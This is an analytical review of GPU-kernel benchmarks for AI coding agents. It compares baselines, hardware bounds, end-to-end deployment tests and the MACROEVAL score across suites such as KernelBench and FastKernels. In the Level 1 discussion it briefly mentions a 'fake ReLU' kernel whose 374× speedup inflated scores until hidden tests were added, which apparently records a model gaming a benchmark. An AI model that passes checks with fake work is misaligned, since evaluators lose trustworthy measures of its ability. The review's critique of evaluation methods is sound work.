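KernelBench-Verified has the cleanest evidence on baselines, because Zhang and colleagues kept the submitted kernels fixed and changed the baseline. The original suite runs PyTorch in FP32 at full precision. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have matrix multiplication units called tensor cores, which can process FP32 inputs by first rounding them to a format called TF32. This rounding, which a programmer can turn on with one line of code, can make large multiplications up to eight times faster, with a loss of accuracy that rarely matters for neural networks.

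The team combined the two baselines with the two sets of correctness tests, which gives four conditions: FP32 with the standard tests, FP32 with the hidden tests, TF32 with the standard tests, and TF32 with the hidden tests. The conditions show how much each change contributed to the fall in GPT-5.5's speedup:

| | FP32, standard tests | After one change | TF32, hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1.37× | 1.17× (hidden tests) | 0.90× |
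| Level 2 | 1.67× | 0.88× (TF32) | 0.85× |

At Level 2, where most tasks contain a large multiplication or convolution, nearly all of the drop came from the baseline. At Level 1, many tasks have no multiplication for TF32 to speed up, and hidden tests played a larger part. A single kernel, the fake ReLU, may account for much of their effect. Its 374× speedup would by itself raise a geometric mean over 100 tasks by about 6%, while the hidden tests lowered the Level 1 average by 15%. Across all levels, GPT-5.5 fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, and no other model did better.

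Zhang and colleagues replaced the baseline's timing without asking the models for new kernels, so the submissions probably still ran their multiplications at full precision. If so, even a submission identical to the reference code would have scored well below 1× on a large multiplication. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that GPT-5.5's kernels are worse than PyTorch. The team acknowledges that the change penalises models that hand the multiplication to NVIDIA's library.

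One of their case studies supports this reading. In a Level 2 task with a multiplication followed by four light operations, GPT-5.5's fused kernel ran at 0.21× the speed of the TF32 baseline. Zhang and colleagues explain that the multiplication dominates the runtime, so fusing the rest saves almost nothing. That would explain a speedup near 1×, but not a slowdown. They estimate that the baseline takes about 0.95 ms, so the submission took about 4.5 ms. The light operations can't account for the difference, but a multiplication at full precision could.

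The team also ran the suite in BF16, where PyTorch uses tensor cores by default, and told the models to write for that format. GPT-5.5 then reached 1.63× at Level 2, though it solved only 84.5% of tasks, compared with 99%. This comparison seems fairer because both sides use the same hardware units. The result suggests that GPT-5.5 gains speed from fusing operators, and that neither FP32 figure, 1.67× or 0.85×, measures the gain well. The right FP32 baseline depends on the user. Full precision is the right baseline for users who need it, but the original score was inflated for those who can accept TF32, since they would already have turned it on.

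### Expert kernels as the baseline

PyTorch isn't what most companies run in their busiest services. In the May 2026 experiments on FastKernels, Oliaro and colleagues timed agents against the code that production software calls, which for some operators is plain PyTorch and for others a kernel that specialists tuned by hand. The strongest agent was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which produced correct kernels for all 88 targets. Its 48 single-operator results split like this:

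| Baseline | Operators | Codex's speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapped PyTorch operators | 22 | 1.16× |
| Expert or vendor kernels | 26 | 0.93× |

Codex's largest gains were 3.72× on layer normalisation and 3.41× on 3D convolution, neither of which had a specialised kernel in production. It did worst on heavily used operations, scoring, for example, 0.28× on a step that sorts tokens by expert and 0.56× on the linear layer. It averaged 0.84× on the 40 composite modules of Level 2, which brought its overall average down to 0.94×. Two other agents, KernelAgent and Dr. Kernel, solved far fewer targets and averaged 0.78× and 0.53× on them.

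Oliaro and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent gain disappears against a baseline that companies would deploy. The split doesn't quite show that, because the two rows contain different operators. Engineers write special kernels for important operations where the effort is worthwhile, and any agent may find those operations harder to improve, whatever the baseline. The 1.16× gain over PyTorch is also real, since production software uses PyTorch for the operators in that row. To isolate the baseline's effect, the team would have to time the same kernels against both baselines.

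Yang and colleagues did that. They compared each model's kernels with two baselines, code from PyTorch's compiler and Alibaba's deployed kernels:

| | Against compiled PyTorch | Against production kernels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.06× | 0.85× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.29× | 0.99× |

GPT-5.5's kernels look three times as fast as the alternative in one column and slower than it in the other. The ranking of the two models also reverses. This happens because each figure is a median over the operators that the model solved, and the operator in the middle changes with the baseline. A geometric mean would avoid the reversal if both agents had solved the same tasks. Writing $T_A$ and $T_B$ for the agents' running times and GM for the geometric mean over tasks,

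$$\frac{\text{GM}(T_{\text{base}}/T_A)}{\text{GM}(T_{\text{base}}/T_B)} = \text{GM}\left(\frac{T_B}{T_A}\right)$$

Under these conditions, the baseline cancels when systems are compared, so a weak baseline inflates every score by the same factor without changing the ranking. It can also change the ranking if the benchmark reports fast_p or medians, or if the systems solve different sets of tasks.

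A single suite can also mix baselines. FlashInfer-Bench compares submissions with FlashInfer, a library of expert kernels, or with PyTorch where the library has no suitable kernel. On two tasks based on real models, the best submission for matrix multiplication ran 116 times faster than its PyTorch reference, and the best for mixture-of-experts ran at 0.16 times the speed of FlashInfer. The winning multiplication called NVIDIA's library, which PyTorch normally uses too, so the reference must have been running unusually slowly. On a consumer GPU, an agent's kernel for the same multiplication beat PyTorch's standard routine by about 5%.

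### Hardware limits in place of a baseline

A speed-of-light bound avoids software baselines by asking how fast the hardware could possibly do the work. A kernel needs at least as long as its arithmetic takes at the GPU's peak rate, and at least as long as its data takes to move at peak bandwidth. These can overlap, so the bound is the larger of the two:

$$T_{\text{bound}} = \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak rate}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{peak bandwidth}}\right)$$

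For the 4,096 × 4,096 multiplication in the KernelBench v0.1 announcement, the arithmetic takes about 0.14 ms on an H100. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 101 megabytes, which takes 0.03 ms, so arithmetic sets the bound at 0.14 ms. If the first matrix has a single row, as when a model generates one token for one user, the arithmetic shrinks by a factor of 4,096. The GPU still has to read the whole second matrix, so memory sets the bound at 0.01 ms.

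Designers have turned the bound into scores in two ways. Yang and colleagues divide the bound by the kernel's time. NVIDIA's SOL Score, which SOL-ExecBench uses, depends on how much of the gap between a baseline and the bound the kernel closes:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{T_{\text{base}} - T_{\text{kernel}}}{T_{\text{base}} - T_{\text{bound}}}$$

Suppose a kernel does the square multiplication in 0.20 ms, and compare it with a weak and a strong baseline:

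| Baseline | Speedup | Gap closed | Share of maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 ms | 4.0× | 91% | 70% |
| 0.22 ms | 1.1× | 25% | 70% |

Only the last column is independent of the baseline. The SOL Score has a fixed target, but a weak baseline still makes a high score easier to get. Unlike a plain speedup, the score shows when a kernel has little room left to improve. A kernel that takes 0.15 ms can hardly get any faster, even if its speedup looks modest.

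The bound can also be far from what anyone achieves. On Atrex-Bench, Opus's kernels matched the speed of the production kernels on the typical operator (0.99×) but reached only about 10% of maximum speed. Dividing one median by the other gives a rough estimate, which suggests that Alibaba's deployed kernels also reach about a tenth of maximum speed on many operators. Yang and colleagues report that the best model attains only 10.7% of the hardware's limit, but this figure is low partly because even expert engineers don't come near that limit. It is also low because the benchmark uses FlyDSL, a programming language that the models had hardly seen in training.

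FastKernels uses no such bounds. The existing kernel is the natural comparison for a company deciding whether to replace it. The bound is more useful for judging how much further a kernel could improve. Yang and colleagues also use the bound to catch evaluation errors, as proposed in the KernelBench v0.1 announcement.

### Baselines that get faster

Production software keeps changing, so a speedup over it has an expiry date. Oliaro and colleagues measured how much vLLM changed between version 0.18.0 in March 2026 and version 0.26.0, 127 days later. They ran 13 models on both versions with the same workloads. A number above 1 means that the newer version processed more requests per second:

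| | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 13 models | 1.03× | 1.07× |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.04× | 2.8× |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.83× | 0.87× |

Most models' speeds hardly changed, but GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that stores its weights in a four-bit format, got much faster on the B200. This newer GPU has hardware support for such formats, and vLLM's developers were still learning to use it. If an agent had doubled the model's speed on a B200 in March, its version would have been much slower than the standard software by late July. Qwen3-VL-235B got slower on both GPUs, so the same optimized code would have scored higher against the later baseline.

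FastKernels handles this by fixing the version of every library for each release. The team reruns the comparison whenever a new vLLM appears, and plans a new benchmark release when any model family's speed changes by more than 10%. Between releases, they suggest dividing an old speedup by the family's average change. This correction is crude. The language-model family on the B200 sped up by 1.44×, but it has only three members, and the two other than GPT-OSS-120B improved by about 3%. If a kernel for one of those two had a speedup of 1.10×, the correction would reduce it to 0.76×, although the true figure is probably still above 1×. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the gain came from the four-bit code, and an unrelated kernel such as a normalisation may not have changed.

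### Separating a task's origin from the rest

Lower scores on FastKernels than on KernelBench can't show that real tasks are harder, because the two suites also differ in their inputs and baselines. Zhang and colleagues lowered GPT-5.5's average on KernelBench to 0.88× without replacing its tasks, close to Codex's 0.94× on FastKernels. The two averages are close partly by luck, but the KernelBench result shows that the tasks' origin isn't needed to explain the gap between the suites.

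A better experiment would pair each sequence of operators from a real model, such as the addition, normalisation and quantisation in a transformer layer, with a sequence chosen by a script. The two would have the same number of operators, the same shapes and number formats, and similar amounts of arithmetic and memory traffic. The designers would discard combinations that cancel out, to avoid measuring degenerate tasks again.

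Each agent would then work on both members of every pair, with both recorded and random input values. For the synthetic member, the team could feed values recorded from the real model into the first operator. Comparing baselines would need no further agent runs, because the team can time the finished kernels against ordinary PyTorch, compiled PyTorch and an expert kernel. No production kernel exists for a synthetic combination, so the same engineers would have to write the expert version for both members of a pair, with the same time limit. The correctness tests, GPU and agent budget would stay fixed throughout.

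Suppose agents averaged a 1.5× speedup over PyTorch on the synthetic tasks and 1.2× on the real ones, with the same kind of inputs. If the difference disappeared when expert kernels were the baseline, the likely explanation would be that PyTorch runs synthetic sequences less efficiently, not that agents are better at them. If it remained, whether the tasks were real or synthetic would itself matter. In either case, the agents' rankings could stay the same. If every agent's speedup were 20% lower on real tasks, the claim that performance depends on which operators an agent faces would hold for the size of the gains but not for the choice between agents.

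## Putting the kernels back into the model

Even with better inputs and stronger baselines, each kernel still runs on its own. When a task comes from a real model, a benchmark can also swap the agent's kernel into that model and run it on real requests. Oliaro and colleagues do this in the current version of FastKernels. Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) matched or beat an agent called KDA at every level when kernels were tested in isolation, but KDA scored three times as high end to end.

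### Five agents in isolation

The team tested five agents on the 11-model subset. Claude Code ran on the model Claude Opus 5, and Codex ran on GPT-5.6. KDA and AKO are harnesses, programs that organise the work of models. In KDA, Claude Opus 5 plans and writes each kernel and GPT-5.6 reviews it. In AKO, one copy of Opus 5 directs fresh copies to rewrite a kernel using different approaches. Dr. Kernel is a much smaller model that its developers trained with reinforcement learning to write kernels.

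Each agent received the production modules, their recorded input shapes and the kernel-level test. It had 133 operators to speed up: 47 at Level 1, 64 at Level 2 and 22 at Level 3. One Level 3 target turned out to be a driver program, not a kernel, so the team scored 21 at that level. The agents spent 6,914 agent-hours in total. The table gives each agent's hours, its average speedup over production code and, in brackets, the number of operators it got right:

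| Agent | Agent-hours | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AKO | 2,234 | 1.84× (45) | 3.35× (64) | 6.48× (18) |
| Claude Code | 1,763 | 1.81× (47) | 2.66× (64) | 4.74× (20) |
| KDA | 2,512 | 1.64× (47) | 2.56× (63) | 3.05× (20) |
| Codex | 321 | 1.62× (47) | 2.87× (64) | 2.92× (19) |
| Dr. Kernel | 85 | 0.93× (31) | 0.59× (18) | 0.97× (4) |

These results are much better than those from May, when Oliaro and colleagues found that no agent's code was faster than production code on average. Based on these figures, a company choosing an agent would pick AKO or Claude Code.

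### When an agent's own kernels meet

The numbers above come from independent mode, in which the agent writes each kernel separately and a Level 3 layer that calls an attention module gets the production version. A company that adopted all of an agent's kernels would run them together, so the team also tested a composed mode. In this mode, the team switched on every winner (a kernel that is correct and at least as fast as production code) at once, so a layer calls the agent's attention module.

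Of the 71 winning Level 3 kernels, 26 gave wrong results in composed mode. Codex produced 18 of the winners and 13 of the failures. At Level 2, where fewer modules sit underneath, 29 of 246 winners failed. Two kernels that are each correct alongside production code can fail together, for example when a new attention kernel returns its output in a different memory layout and the layer kernel above it is written for the old one.

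The speedups also shrank. The speedup of Claude Code's version of the YOLOv10 backbone, the part of the object detector that extracts features from an image, fell from 30.3× to 7.2×. KDA's and AKO's surviving Level 3 winners lost 12% to 14% of their speedup on average.

In sequential mode, the agent keeps its Level 1 winners fixed, writes Level 2 kernels on top of them, and then writes Level 3 kernels on top of both. This produced 80 correct Level 3 winners across the five agents, compared with 45 in composed mode. Some of that improvement could come from having a second try, because the agents spent about 2,270 more hours on the rewrite. A fairer control would have given them the same hours to rewrite the kernels independently. Sequential mode also didn't help every agent, since KDA's Level 2 kernels were about 10% slower than in composed mode.

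KernelBench's separate levels can't reveal failures like these.

### Running whole models

For the end-to-end test, the team put each agent's independent and sequential winners into all 11 models, for a total of 110 deployments. Only 22 ran correctly without changes, and KDA accounted for 10 of them.

A single bad kernel is enough to make a deployment fail, so a 20% success rate doesn't mean that most of the kernels were broken. Each deployment replaced about 14 kernels on average. If each kernel worked 89% of the time, independently of the others, all 14 would work together about 20% of the time (0.89¹⁴ ≈ 0.20). The real failures weren't independent, so this is only a rough guide.

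When a model crashed or its outputs were badly wrong, the team looked for the kernel responsible, removed it and tried again. It identified a cause for 245 removals, counting a kernel once for each model it broke:

| Cause | Removals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed while the model was running | 127 | 52% |
| Conflicted with PyTorch's compiler | 84 | 34% |
| Ran but gave wrong outputs | 27 | 11% |
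| Failed to load | 4 | 2% |
| Hung | 3 | 1% |

Many of the crashes came from input shapes that the kernel-level test had never produced. Serving software adds new requests to a batch as old ones finish, so the number of tokens changes from step to step. The kernel-level test covers at most five cases per operator, so a kernel can win without being tested on the sizes in between.

The compiler conflicts have a different cause. PyTorch's compiler traces a model's Python code to build a graph it can optimise. Some agents' embedding kernels called their own C++ code in a way the compiler couldn't trace. Some position-encoding kernels fixed the batch size at the first value they received.

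The wrong outputs are the most worrying failures because nothing crashes. With one set of kernels, the image generator FLUX.1 produced textures instead of pictures. With another, the Minecraft model Oasis returned values that weren't numbers. The kernel-level test may have missed some of these errors because it uses mostly random inputs and passes an output if 99% of its entries are within tolerance, even though one invalid value can spread through a whole network.

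Most of these failures can be exposed without a full model. A test that compiled each kernel inside a small wrapper and ran it at a few dozen sizes would probably catch many of the crashes and compiler conflicts, which make up 86% of the identified causes. The 22 out of 110 result therefore partly reflects gaps in FastKernels' kernel-level test, the only test the agents had while they worked.

After the removals, 82 of the 110 deployments met the team's standard for correctness. In 24 of the other 28, the search for a working subset ran out of attempts. In the remaining four, the model ran but its outputs were too far from the reference.

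With the surviving kernels put back, the models ran at between 0.96× and 1.25× their original speed, depending on the agent and mode. Oliaro and colleagues contrast this with speedups of 1.6× to 6.6× in isolation. The 1.25× is the best agent's average, and some models gained far more, with speedups of up to 2.2× for YOLOv10, 1.7× for the protein model OpenFold3 and 1.5× for GLA, a language model with linear attention. Mainstream language models hardly changed speed. Llama-3.1's throughput, for example, changed by between −4% and +2%.

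### How much of the shrinkage is arithmetic

Even perfect kernels would lose most of their apparent speedup inside a model, because they account for only part of its running time. If the new kernels replace code that takes a share p of the time, and they run s times as fast, the earlier formula for combined speedup reduces to Amdahl's law:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a language model takes 10 ms to generate a token. Library matrix multiplications and attention take 6 ms, and the agent can't improve them. Scheduling on the CPU and communication between GPUs take 1 ms. The other kernels take 3 ms, and the agent makes them three times as fast. They now take 1 ms, so the token takes 8 ms and the overall speedup is 1.25×. If those kernels took no time at all, the overall speedup would be only 1.43×.

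The same formula can be used to find what share of the original running time the replaced code took. For a 1.25× overall speedup, that share must have been about 24% if the new kernels run 6.6 times as fast, or about 53% if they run 1.6 times as fast. Both shares are plausible, so the drop from 1.6–6.6× to 1.25× isn't by itself evidence that the tasks were badly built.

How much there is to gain depends on the model. Agarwal and colleagues profiled seven workloads and measured the share of time in "addressable" kernels, meaning those outside the heavily tuned libraries for matrix multiplication, attention and convolution. Amdahl's law turns each share into a ceiling, the speedup if the addressable kernels took no time:

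| Workload | Addressable share | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-weight language model | 8.9% | 1.10× |
| 14-billion-weight language model | 16.8% | 1.20× |
| ResNet-50, an image classifier | 46.1% | 1.86× |
| DLRM, a recommendation model | 58.2% | 2.39× |

Realistic gains are much lower than the ceilings. Agarwal and colleagues built 12 recommendation tasks, and GPT-5.6 beat the baseline on five of them, with a median speedup of 1.55×. From this they project that new kernels would save about 8.6% of DLRM's running time, though they didn't run the full model. This fits FastKernels, where the large gains came from vision and science models, not standard language models. Gains also depend on the operator within a single production system. Using the shares that Yang and colleagues derived from Alibaba's services, doubling the speed of the main attention operator would give an overall speedup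 of about 1.22×, while doubling the speed of RMSNorm would give 1.01×.

Amdahl's law is only part of the explanation. A Level 3 kernel can be a whole transformer layer, and the layers account for nearly all of a language model's GPU time. A layer that really ran four times as fast should make the model almost four times as fast, but the model didn't speed up that much. In some cases the team had removed the fast layer because it crashed. Another likely reason is launch overhead, the time spent starting each kernel. Production software avoids most of this overhead by recording long sequences of kernel launches and replaying them together (a feature called CUDA graphs). If the isolated baseline includes the overhead and the baseline inside the model doesn't, an agent that merges many small kernels will look much better in isolation.

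### Testing the MACROEVAL score

FastKernels combines the end-to-end results into a score called MACROEVAL:

$$\text{Score} = \text{speedup} \times \text{correctness} \times \text{coverage}$$

Speedup is a geometric mean that weights throughput and response time equally, and it includes only valid models. Coverage is the share of models that are valid. All three parts are averages over the benchmark's eight model categories, so YOLOv10, the only model in its category, counts as much as the three linear-attention models combined.

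Correctness depends on a discrepancy d between the outputs with the agent's kernels and with the production ones. For language models, d is the share of positions where the two choose a different next token after the same text. Each request receives

$$C = \begin{cases} 1 & d \le g \\ \dfrac{f-d}{f-g} & g < d < f \\ 0 & d \ge f \end{cases}$$

The lower threshold g comes from running the production code twice and measuring how much the outputs differ. The upper threshold f is 0.5. A model is valid if its average C is at least 0.9.

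This is fairly lenient. For GPT-OSS-120B, g is 0.001, so kernels can change about one token choice in 20 and still count as valid, although the production code's own choices almost never change between runs. KDA's kernels changed 1.4% of the choices and scored about 0.97. Many of those changes are probably near-ties between two tokens, but a careful company might want to check them.

The table shows the leaderboard plus one hypothetical entry implied by the formula. Two speedups are approximate because they come from dividing the score by its other two factors.

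| Entry | Valid models | Speedup | Correctness | Coverage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDA, independent | 11 | 1.13× | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| KDA, sequential | 11 | about 1.05× | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| *No changes at all* | 11 | 1.00× | about 1.00 | 1.00 | about 1.00 |
| AKO, sequential | 9 | 1.25× | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Dr. Kernel, independent | 9 | 0.98× | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Dr. Kernel, sequential | 9 | 0.99× | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
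| Codex, sequential | 8 | 1.10× | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| AKO, independent | 7 | 1.15× | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Claude Code, independent | 6 | 1.09× | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Claude Code, sequential | 7 | about 1.10× | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Codex, independent | 5 | 0.96× | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

An agent that returned the production code unchanged would outrank eight of the ten entries. Dr. Kernel comes close to doing that. It wrote few winning kernels, so it had few chances to break anything, and it ranks above Claude Code despite being far worse at writing kernels.

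A deployment score can reasonably rank an unchanged model above a broken one. But the formula penalises a failed model twice, once in correctness and once in coverage. If coverage alone counted, KDA's lead over Claude Code would shrink from about 3.2 times to 2 times.

The formula also assumes that a company would have to keep kernels that failed. In practice, an engineer who found that a model didn't work with the new kernels would go back to the old ones, at a speedup of 1×. Under that policy, a rough estimate of the average speedup from the published figures is about 1.2× for AKO's sequential kernels, 1.13× for KDA's and about 1.05× for Claude Code's independent kernels. KDA would still beat Claude Code, but by less than 10%. AKO's lead comes from response times, and on throughput alone it and KDA would be practically level.

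Halving or doubling the correctness thresholds preserves the order of the top four entries but not of the rest, although Oliaro and colleagues state that the ranking survives. Codex's sequential kernels, for example, move between fifth and ninth place. With the thresholds halved, KDA's best score falls to 0.78, and making no changes would beat all ten entries.

### What the tasks' origin contributed

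The misleading ranking came from top-down tasks. Every operator came from a real model and kept a production interface, the team had run the four audit checks on it, and agents competed against production code at recorded shapes. Claude Code still looked at least as good as KDA until the kernels were put back into the models. Deriving tasks from real models was therefore not enough to make kernel-level scores predict performance in deployment.

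The origin of the tasks may still affect how well scores predict end-to-end results. To find out, someone would have to run the same five agents on KernelBench or SOL-ExecBench and check whether those scores predict the end-to-end results better or worse than FastKernels' own kernel-level scores. Nobody seems to have done this.

Taking tasks from real models meant each kernel could be tested in one. KernelBench's random combinations have no original model, and SOL-ExecBench's subgraphs would need connecting code before they could be put back into theirs. In FastKernels, only 4 of the 245 identified failures came from kernels that did not load, which suggests that matching the production interfaces worked.

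It is less clear why KDA's kernels survived better. Oliaro and colleagues credit its planning and review steps, since KDA and Claude Code use the same Claude model. But KDA also had another company's model as a reviewer, and it used 42% more agent-hours and nearly three times as many tokens, any of which could have helped.

Other evidence does show that a harness can matter a great deal. Nangia, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ISO-Bench*, gave agents 54 real performance problems from the history of vLLM and SGLang. An agent succeeded if it worked on the right bottleneck and came within 5% of the human fix or beat it. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two harnesses, Claude Code and a modified version of ByteDance's TRAE:

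| | vLLM (39 tasks) | SGLang (15 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 46.2% | 26.7% |
| TRAE | 28.2% | 80.0% |

With the same model, one harness did much better on vLLM and the other did much better on SGLang, although vLLM and SGLang do the same job. This is a reason to be cautious about any ranking based on 11 models. FastKernels' sample is also thinner than it looks, because six of the eight categories contain only one model and three of the five agents use the same version of Claude.

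One result can therefore change a score substantially. Claude Code's independent kernels failed on OpenFold3 with an average discrepancy of 0.207, when about 0.19 would have passed. Had they passed, its coverage would have risen from 0.52 to about 0.65. Each agent also ran only once in each mode, so it is unknown how much the results vary by chance. KDA's independent kernels raised OpenFold3's throughput by 7%, while its sequential ones cut it by 38%. The team that designed the benchmark and its score produced all the agent results, using one type of GPU, the B200.

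### Evidence from other teams

No outside team appears to have repeated the FastKernels experiment, but several have put generated kernels into serving software or measured related skills.

*KForge* (Sereda, Bartan and colleagues, 2026) used an agent to rewrite three kernels for gpt-oss-20b, a smaller version of GPT-OSS-120B. The baseline was TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving software. At the batch size used in the full-model test, the new kernels ran at 1.13×, 1.08× and 0.99× the speed of the originals. Full-model throughput rose by 2.12% and varied by less than 0.1% over seven runs, so the gain is almost certainly real.

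The speedup in the full model is larger than the isolated timings suggest. In those timings, the three kernels save at most about a third of a microsecond per call, which adds up to roughly 0.6% of the time for each generation step over the model's 24 layers. Isolated tests can apparently understate a kernel's value as well as overstate it. Sereda and colleagues argue more generally that a kernel that looks modest alone may combine well with the operations around it, while a faster one may force extra conversions or prevent the compiler from fusing neighbouring operations.

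*FlashInfer-Bench* has the best counterexample to the misranking. Its designers swapped three versions of one kernel, a fused addition and normalisation, into SGLang while it served Llama-3.1-8B to 64 users at once:

| Version | Kernel alone | Whole request |
|---|---|---|
| FlashInfer's expert kernel | 0.0112 ms | 934 ms |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0160 ms | 939 ms |
| GPT-5 | 0.0247 ms | 1,055 ms |

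The kernels ranked in the same order in the full system as they did in isolation, but the differences between them did not grow in proportion. Gemini's kernel was 0.0048 ms slower than the expert one and added 5 ms to a request. At the same rate, GPT-5's kernel should have added about 14 ms, but it added 121 ms. The test was small, with one kind of kernel and four requests per measurement. All three kernels were also already known to work, whereas in FastKernels the ranking changed because some kernels didn't work.

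*Φ-Bench* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the skills involved rather than finished kernels, using 85 tasks built from the code of real systems for training and running language models. Some tasks require a single kernel, some require a feature that spans many files, and ten require making a system faster by any means. All eight models tested did worse on the multi-file features than on the kernels. This fits the finding that agents can write a good kernel and still fail to make it work in a larger program, although the study didn't test whether success on the kernel tasks predicts success on the multi-file features, or the reverse.

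End-to-end tests are much more informative, but a benchmark that used nothing else would need a lot of GPU time. In *A2Optimizer*, Lee, Jeun and colleagues (2026) let agents optimise a language-model server with eight GPUs for 24 hours. Testing one change at five levels of demand took about 1.3 hours. Only a third of that was measurement, and most of the rest was spent restarting the server and warming it up. The agents submitted 17 changes to the code or settings. Eight didn't help enough and three failed outright, and those 11 occupied the server for 11.3 hours. Lee and colleagues therefore try most changes in a simulator that runs on ordinary processors, and save the GPUs for checking correctness and confirming promising changes.

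## The case for synthetic tasks

Synthetic tasks don't allow end-to-end tests, because there is no model to put the kernel back into, but they have other strengths. Designers can aim each task at a single skill, write new tasks at any time, include operators that no model uses yet, and avoid running whole models. Some of these advantages are smaller than they look, but tasks taken from real work have failed too.

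### Testing one skill at a time

When a kernel fails inside a whole model, the fault could lie in the arithmetic, the memory layout, the compiler or another kernel. A small invented task leaves fewer suspects. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBenchX*, sorted 176 tasks into 15 categories to find out where AI systems fail. Their suite extends TritonBench-T, which Yu and colleagues describe as 166 fusion tasks derived from PyTorch operators. The systems had to write kernels in Triton, a programming language for GPUs. The table gives the share of correct kernels in four categories:

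| Category | Tasks | AutoTriton | GEAK | KernelAgent | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical functions | 36 | 30.6% | 36.1% | 44.4% | 50.0% |
| Matrix multiplication | 10 | 20.0% | 40.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fusion | 60 | 10.0% | 23.3% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Quantisation | 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All 15 categories | 176 | 17.0% | 30.7% | 10.8% | 22.7% |

KernelAgent solved only 10.8% of the tasks overall, but it beat GEAK on mathematical functions, which accounted for 16 of its 19 correct kernels. It solved none of the 60 fusion tasks. Both systems ran on the same DeepSeek model, so the difference comes from how the two harnesses used it. Wang and colleagues write that the systems solved the mathematical tasks consistently, but the best system solved only half of them.

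Small tasks can also show exactly what a kernel got wrong. One fusion task replaces every number x with $e^x$ and takes the mean. GPU programs process arrays in fixed-size blocks and pad the unused places in the last block, in this case with zeros. GEAK's kernel added the padding before taking the exponentials, and since $e^0 = 1$, each padded place added 1 to the sum. With 1,000 numbers and blocks of 256, for example, the last block has 24 unused places, so the mean is 0.024 too high. With 1,024 numbers there is no padding, so the error disappears. Llama-3.1-8B's main dimensions, 4,096 and 14,336, are both multiples of 256, so a task that used only those sizes would not reveal the mistake.

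Even in this task, an error could have more than one cause. In the code that Wang and colleagues print, one block resets the total to zero while other blocks may already be adding to it, and they don't mention this fault.

The comparison between categories is also less reliable than it appears. Category explained 9.4% of the variation in correctness, and the choice of system explained 3.3%. But 15 categories give a statistical model more freedom to fit chance patterns than four systems do, and both factors leave most of the variation unexplained. Three categories in the full results (convolution, pooling and random numbers) have only two tasks each, so solving one task gives a 50% success rate.

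The low scores are also out of date. *D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave five newer models up to 350 turns on each of 26 tasks, including attention and quantisation, and 93.1% of the results were correct. Each model attempted every task twice, once with a written explanation of the expert's design and once without. The tasks come from production systems and specialised libraries such as vLLM and FlashAttention, so the study is also a counterexample to the claim that only invented tasks can isolate a skill.

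One task comes from Muon, an algorithm for training neural networks, and repeatedly updates a 4,096 × 11,008 matrix. The expert design combines several updates into one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and applies it to the large matrix at the end. This saves time because multiplying two of the square matrices takes 37% as much arithmetic as multiplying a square matrix by the large one. An agent that doesn't use this design could be slow even if its multiplications are perfectly tuned.

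For the three models that solved every task both times, the explanations raised the average speedup from 1.69× to 2.49×, so part of the original gap must have come from not finding the right design. The models also had trouble writing the code. Even with the explanations, the five models' kernels scored only 70 out of 100 for how fully they carried out the design. A language model judged this, so the score is weaker evidence than the running times. The study isolates the skill through a controlled comparison, which works with both real and invented tasks. Invented tasks make such comparisons easier because the designer can change one property, such as the length of an array, without changing anything else.

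### New tasks and public answers

An agent may have already seen the answers to tasks taken from well-known models. Yu and colleagues list public code that can serve as training data for kernel-writing models, including FlashAttention, FlashInfer, vLLM and SGLang. The baselines in FastKernels include kernels from some of these libraries.

A script can produce new tasks faster than anyone can publish solutions. For example, a script that picks one of 10 heavy operators and then two to five of 20 light ones, in any order and with repeats, can generate more than 33 million sequences. The designer could also measure memorisation by generating a second batch with the same script and comparing an agent's scores on the old and new tasks.

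New combinations still consist of familiar parts, though. An agent that remembers a fast matrix multiplication can reuse it in every sequence that contains one. Some combinations will also be degenerate, so each batch needs an audit. Real tasks can also be new, since developers keep releasing models and companies have private code.

How much a leaked kernel helps depends on the baseline. An agent that remembers FlashAttention can record a large speedup over ordinary PyTorch without any new idea, but if the baseline is already the expert kernel, reproducing it gives a speedup of only 1×. FastKernels gives agents the production module to start from, so the remaining risk is that an agent remembers a better kernel, perhaps from a later release of the same library. A company that only wants a fast kernel may not care whether the agent remembered or invented it, but the difference matters a lot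 to someone who wants to know whether the agent could write kernels for an unfamiliar design.

### Operators that no model uses yet

A suite built from existing models can't include an operator that nobody has put in a model. Researchers need kernels for such operators, because a promising design may look too slow until someone writes a good kernel for it. KernelBench includes a small example of such a task, which uses ReLU in place of softmax in attention.

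It is hard to decide which unused operators to include. Nearly all possible ones are useless, and a random selection wouldn't represent the operators that future research will use. A script that combines PyTorch's operators also can't produce an operator that PyTorch lacks, so a person has to invent the most interesting tasks. Suites of real models can also test some uncommon operators by including little-used designs, as FastKernels does with RetNet and GLA. A fair test would take a synthetic suite from a few years ago and check whether agents' scores on it predict their results on operators that became popular later.

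### What synthetic tasks save

Oliaro and colleagues tested agents on only 11 of their 47 models because a long-running agent needs about 2,000 agent-hours for that subset. Synthetic tasks would require most of this time too. Claude Code, for example, spent an average of 8.8 hours on each operator when it wrote the kernels independently. At that pace, KernelBench's 250 tasks would take about 2,200 hours. Simpler tasks may need less time, but benchmarks that run quickly usually do so because the agent gets only a few attempts.

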